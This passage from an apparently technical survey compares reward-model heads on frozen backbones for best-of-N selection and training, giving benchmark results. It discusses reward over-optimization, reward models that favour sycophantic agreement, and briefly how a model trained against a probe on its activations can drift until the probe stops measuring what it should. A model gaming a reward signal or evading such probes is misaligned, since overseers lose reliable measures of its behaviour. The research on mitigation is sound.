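| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.8% | 66.8% | 77.6% | 74.0% | 76.0% | 88.4% |

The head on the larger backbone scores higher on benchmarks, but it chose better answers for only one of the two generators. The heads helped most with the 8-billion-weight generator, which often repeated the same wrong answer, so a majority vote couldn't correct it. Even with that generator, the likelihood method did about as well as the trained heads. On two standard sets of mathematics and university-level questions, the majority vote beat the heads by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

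The heads didn't help with captions. About 37% of the model's ordinary captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture, averaged over four tests. When the head on the 8-billion-weight backbone picked each caption from 16 candidates, the share was 40%, about the same as with random picks (39%). A perfect selector would have reached 8%, so the candidates did include better captions.

A further test explains the failure. Li and colleagues planted altered copies among the real candidates, and every scorer ranked an original above its altered copy at least 93% of the time. The heads had therefore learned the distinction in their training pairs, but this did not help them choose among 16 captions with different mistakes.

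### Learning from the generator's own errors

Li and colleagues then trained heads on the kind of comparison that selection requires. They used programs to check the generator's candidates against known answers for questions and against a list of objects in the picture for captions. They then made 3,462 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect answer to the same prompt. About 30% of the pairs were captions.

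With the new head, the share of captions mentioning absent objects fell to 32%, 5.1 points lower than for the model's ordinary captions. The improvement was still 4.1 points on images that Li and colleagues had left out of training. However, the head's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 61.5% on VL-RewardBench overall and from 76.9% to 68.8% on its hallucination questions.

The captioning result is weakened because the same object check supplied the training labels and measured the result. A caption passes if it names no absent object from a fixed list, even when it is vague or wrong about colours and positions. The loss on benchmarks may be avoidable. On the 4-billion-weight backbone, a head trained first on altered captions scored 68.0% on VL-RewardBench, and 69.0% after further training on checked answers.

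The approach also worked for choosing among generated images. An image generator made 12 pictures for each of 160 difficult prompts, and a program checked whether each picture showed the right objects, colours and positions. Random picks passed 76.5% of the time. Picks by a head trained on 3,000 checked pairs of images passed 5.4 percentage points more often, though this gain is uncertain (95% interval 0.5 to 10.3). Picks by a head trained on altered captions passed 6.5 points less often than random picks.

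Training the generator on the head's choices has not shown a similar benefit. Li and colleagues used DPO to fine-tune the 2-billion-weight model on pairs of its own answers. Before training, 44.6% of its captions mentioned an absent object. The share fell to 39.0% when a head had picked the better and worse answers, to 41.4% with checked pairs, and to 41.2% with random pairs. With 500 test captions, the differences between the trained models could be due to chance. Training on the head's pairs also shortened the captions by 7%, which gives them fewer chances to mention an absent object.

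### Heads that read the generator's own activations

For reasoning problems, the activations of the model that wrote an answer contain information about whether the answer is right. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, built a small reward model called SWIFT on these activations. For each token t, it joins the activations of all layers into one vector and computes two weighted sums. One sum is a score r_t, and a logistic function turns the other into an importance g_t between 0 and 1. The answer's score is the weighted average

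R = Σ_t g_t r_t / Σ_t g_t.

This takes about 270,000 trained weights on Llama-3.1-8B. Because the labels record whether an answer is correct, the results concern how useful a frozen network is for checking answers, not for modelling what people prefer.

Guo and colleagues compared SWIFT with six large reward models and with a version of one of them, EurusRM-7B, fine-tuned on the same tasks with answers from the same generators. The table shows the accuracy of the selected answers, averaged over three generators.

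| Task | Fine-tuned EurusRM, N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | SWIFT, N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 49.6% | 52.4% | 51.3% | 54.3% | 58.5% | 59.7% |
| GSM8K | 85.8% | 89.1% | 90.2% | 86.8% | 89.7% | 90.5% |
| AQuA-RAT | 65.8% | 70.4% | 67.6% | 68.6% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| Code comprehension | 56.8% | 64.9% | 69.4% | 61.8% | 74.7% | 78.7% |
| HellaSwag | 75.3% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% | 82.1% | 82.9% |

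SWIFT was ahead throughout and kept improving up to 64 candidates. On MATH and AQuA-RAT, two sets of mathematics problems, the fine-tuned model's accuracy dropped slightly between 16 and 64 candidates.

Before the extra fine-tuning, selecting answers by EurusRM-7B's score led to severe over-optimization when Ministral-8B answered AQuA-RAT problems. Ministral-8B got 56.6% of the problems right with a single attempt, but accuracy fell to 27.2% when EurusRM-7B's score was used to choose the best of 64 attempts. After EurusRM-7B was fine-tuned on the task, accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 78.0% for SWIFT. Training on answers from the task therefore made a much larger difference than the choice between these two scorers.

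This comes close to comparing frozen and fine-tuned scorers under equal optimization pressure, but SWIFT reads the generator's activations from when it produced the answer, while EurusRM uses a different network and reads only the finished text. SWIFT's advantage may therefore come from its input rather than from keeping the network frozen.

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, come close in a different way. (This is a different Wang from the one who studied the many senses of visual similarity.) They trained reward models on the same preferences with the same backbones, either changing all the weights or fixing some of them. On RewardBench, fixing some weights raised accuracy from 74.1% to 74.9% for an 8-billion-weight model and lowered it from 72.8% to 70.5% for a 3-billion-weight one. They also selected the best of up to 244 answers and scored the selected answers with a separate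 reward model. Quality fell for the baseline models once KL divergence exceeded 3, which corresponds to choosing among about 54 answers. The paper describes this decline for the baselines as a group, so it is unclear whether fixing weights made a difference. A partly fixed network also differs from a light head on a frozen backbone. Their own model, GRAM, which learns to write pairs of answers before it learns to compare them, largely avoided the decline despite being fine-tuned.

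So neither study isolates the effect of freezing. Doing so would require comparing a light head with a fine-tuned model that uses the same backbone, is trained on the same labels, and selects from the same candidates.

A compromise is to fine-tune the backbone while also training it to keep producing good text. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) introduced this method. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it raised RewardBench accuracy from 74.1% to 77.4% for the larger model but lowered it from 72.8% to 71.2% for the smaller one.

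All of these selection methods leave the generator unchanged. Training a model against a probe on its own activations adds the risk that the activations will change until the probe no longer measures what it used to.

### Why accuracy is not enough for training

Selection depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a model writes a good answer with probability p and a mediocre one otherwise. Raising the log odds of the good answer by a small amount raises the average score by that amount times

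p(1 − p) × (good score − mediocre score).

If p = 0.5, the product is 0.125 when the scores are 0.5 apart and 0.0025 when they are 0.01 apart. The training signal is fifty times weaker in the second case, even though both scorers rank the answers perfectly. Rescaling all scores doesn't always help, because a scorer may use most of its range on nonsense that the model almost never writes.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) generalize this argument using the variance of the scores given to a model's own answers to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

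To test this, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B with several reward models, using ArmoRM in place of human judgment. They made one of the reward models by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores while keeping their order. They then rescaled all the reward models to make their variances comparable. The table shows some of these reward models.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
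|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with shrunken gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The version of ArmoRM with shrunken gaps improved the answers significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the trained reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. This advantage was temporary, and with longer training the gains from inaccurate reward models level off sooner and can reverse.

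After one pass, variance correlated with the real improvement at 0.83, and accuracy on other models' answers correlated with it at −0.51. The negative correlation partly reflects the inclusion of a reward model built to be accurate but have low variance, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the improvement, at 0.94.

Razin and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models in the usual way, but the argument about gaps doesn't depend on how a scorer was trained. So training a model with a light head can be slow even if the head selects answers well. A developer can check for this beforehand by scoring several of the model's answers to each prompt and measuring how widely the scores spread. In a second experiment with public reward models, Razin and colleagues also found that which reward model led to the largest real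 improvement depended on the language model they trained.

### Several heads on one encoder

One remedy for over-optimization is to train several scorers and trust a high score only if they all give one. Suppose three scorers give one answer 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, and another 3.5, 2.2 and 0.9. The second answer has a higher average but a lower minimum. Ranking by the minimum avoids answers that get high scores from only some of the scorers.

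To save compute, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three linear heads on one shared encoder instead of training three complete reward models, and used the lowest of the three scores. They trained a 1.3-billion-weight language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and measured the quality of its outputs with a larger reward model. With a single head, quality rose and then fell. Using three heads reduced this decline and worked about as well as using three separate models, but needed one pass of reward-model training instead of three.

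Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder together with the heads, so their result may not hold for a frozen backbone. On a frozen backbone with a fixed quadratic penalty, three linear heads fully trained on the same labels would be identical, so taking their lowest score would be the same as using one head. For the heads to differ, each would need different labels, such as a different random sample of the comparisons. Even then, no head could correct an error that comes from the shared representation. In earlier work that Ahmed and colleagues cite, disagreement between heads on a shared backbone was only weakly related to actual errors.

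### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the score of answers unlike those the generator normally writes. They train a small network P to reproduce a frozen reward model's internal activations T on typical answers. This requires no human labels. The small network reproduces activations poorly for answers unlike its training data, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The penalized score is

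r(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²,

where r is the original score and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The researchers generated up to 512 answers per question with Llama-3.2-3B and trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table shows accuracy at the number of answers that gave the highest accuracy and, after the arrow, at 512 answers.

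| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, selecting by the penalty alone worked better than combining it with the reward model. The reward model was evidently poor at these tasks, so choosing the most typical answer was safer than relying on its score.

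Format probably explains part of the improvement. Yu and colleagues show a wrong answer that the reward model ranked first of 1,000. It had a long explanation but lacked the required final line, and the penalty moved it to 996th. An unusual format makes an answer look unfamiliar and may also keep an automatic checker from finding its result. The penalty could help less with open-ended requests, where the best answer may be unusual.

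Familiarity also has to relate to what the reward model measures. When the small network learned to reproduce a random network's activations instead of the reward model's, the best accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates was 74.9% rather than 81.0%. Predictors that reproduced the activations more closely didn't do better, apparently because they also reproduced them well for unfamiliar answers.

### Removing directions for length, position and hedging

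If a score depends on a known surface cue, a developer can try to remove that cue from the representation. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with five reward models that other developers had fine-tuned. To find a direction for answer length, they subtracted the average representation of correct answers to mathematics problems from the average representation of longer versions of the same answers. They scaled the difference to a unit vector p, then replaced each representation h with h − (p·h)p before the last layer computed the score.

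When the last layer is linear with weights w, this has the same effect as changing the weights:

w·(h − (p·h)p) = (w − (w·p)p)·h.

A developer with a frozen backbone can therefore correct the head once and leave the stored representations unchanged. In the earlier example, the head's weights for accuracy and length were both 1.06. Removing the length direction (0, 1) leaves 1.06 for accuracy and 0 for length.

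The oldest of the five models was biased towards long answers. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to prevent this, were so biased against long answers that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Removing the length direction reduced the bias in both cases. When Fein and colleagues selected the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. On RewardBench 2, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. So the method removes the bias with little loss of accuracy, but doesn't make the scorer much better at judging quality. Mukherjee and Sitaram found the same pattern when they removed a length direction from language-model judges.

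All five reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure", and they picked the correct answer 22.6% less often when it was hedged. Removing a direction for hedging greatly reduced this penalty. The same method worked for position bias, a preference for answers in certain places in a list, in three of the five models.

No single direction captured the tendency to agree with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that reward models could judge correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the answer that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement didn't solve the problem, because the models also became less likely to favour agreement when the user was right, or got worse in other ways. In these representations, the signal for agreement overlaps with signals that the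 score depends on.

Reward models' preferences for a particular language model's writing style look similarly hard to remove. All five reward models gave somewhat higher or lower scores to answers typical of certain language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Fein and colleagues expect that removing one direction would not be enough, because style is mixed with content and depends on the prompt.
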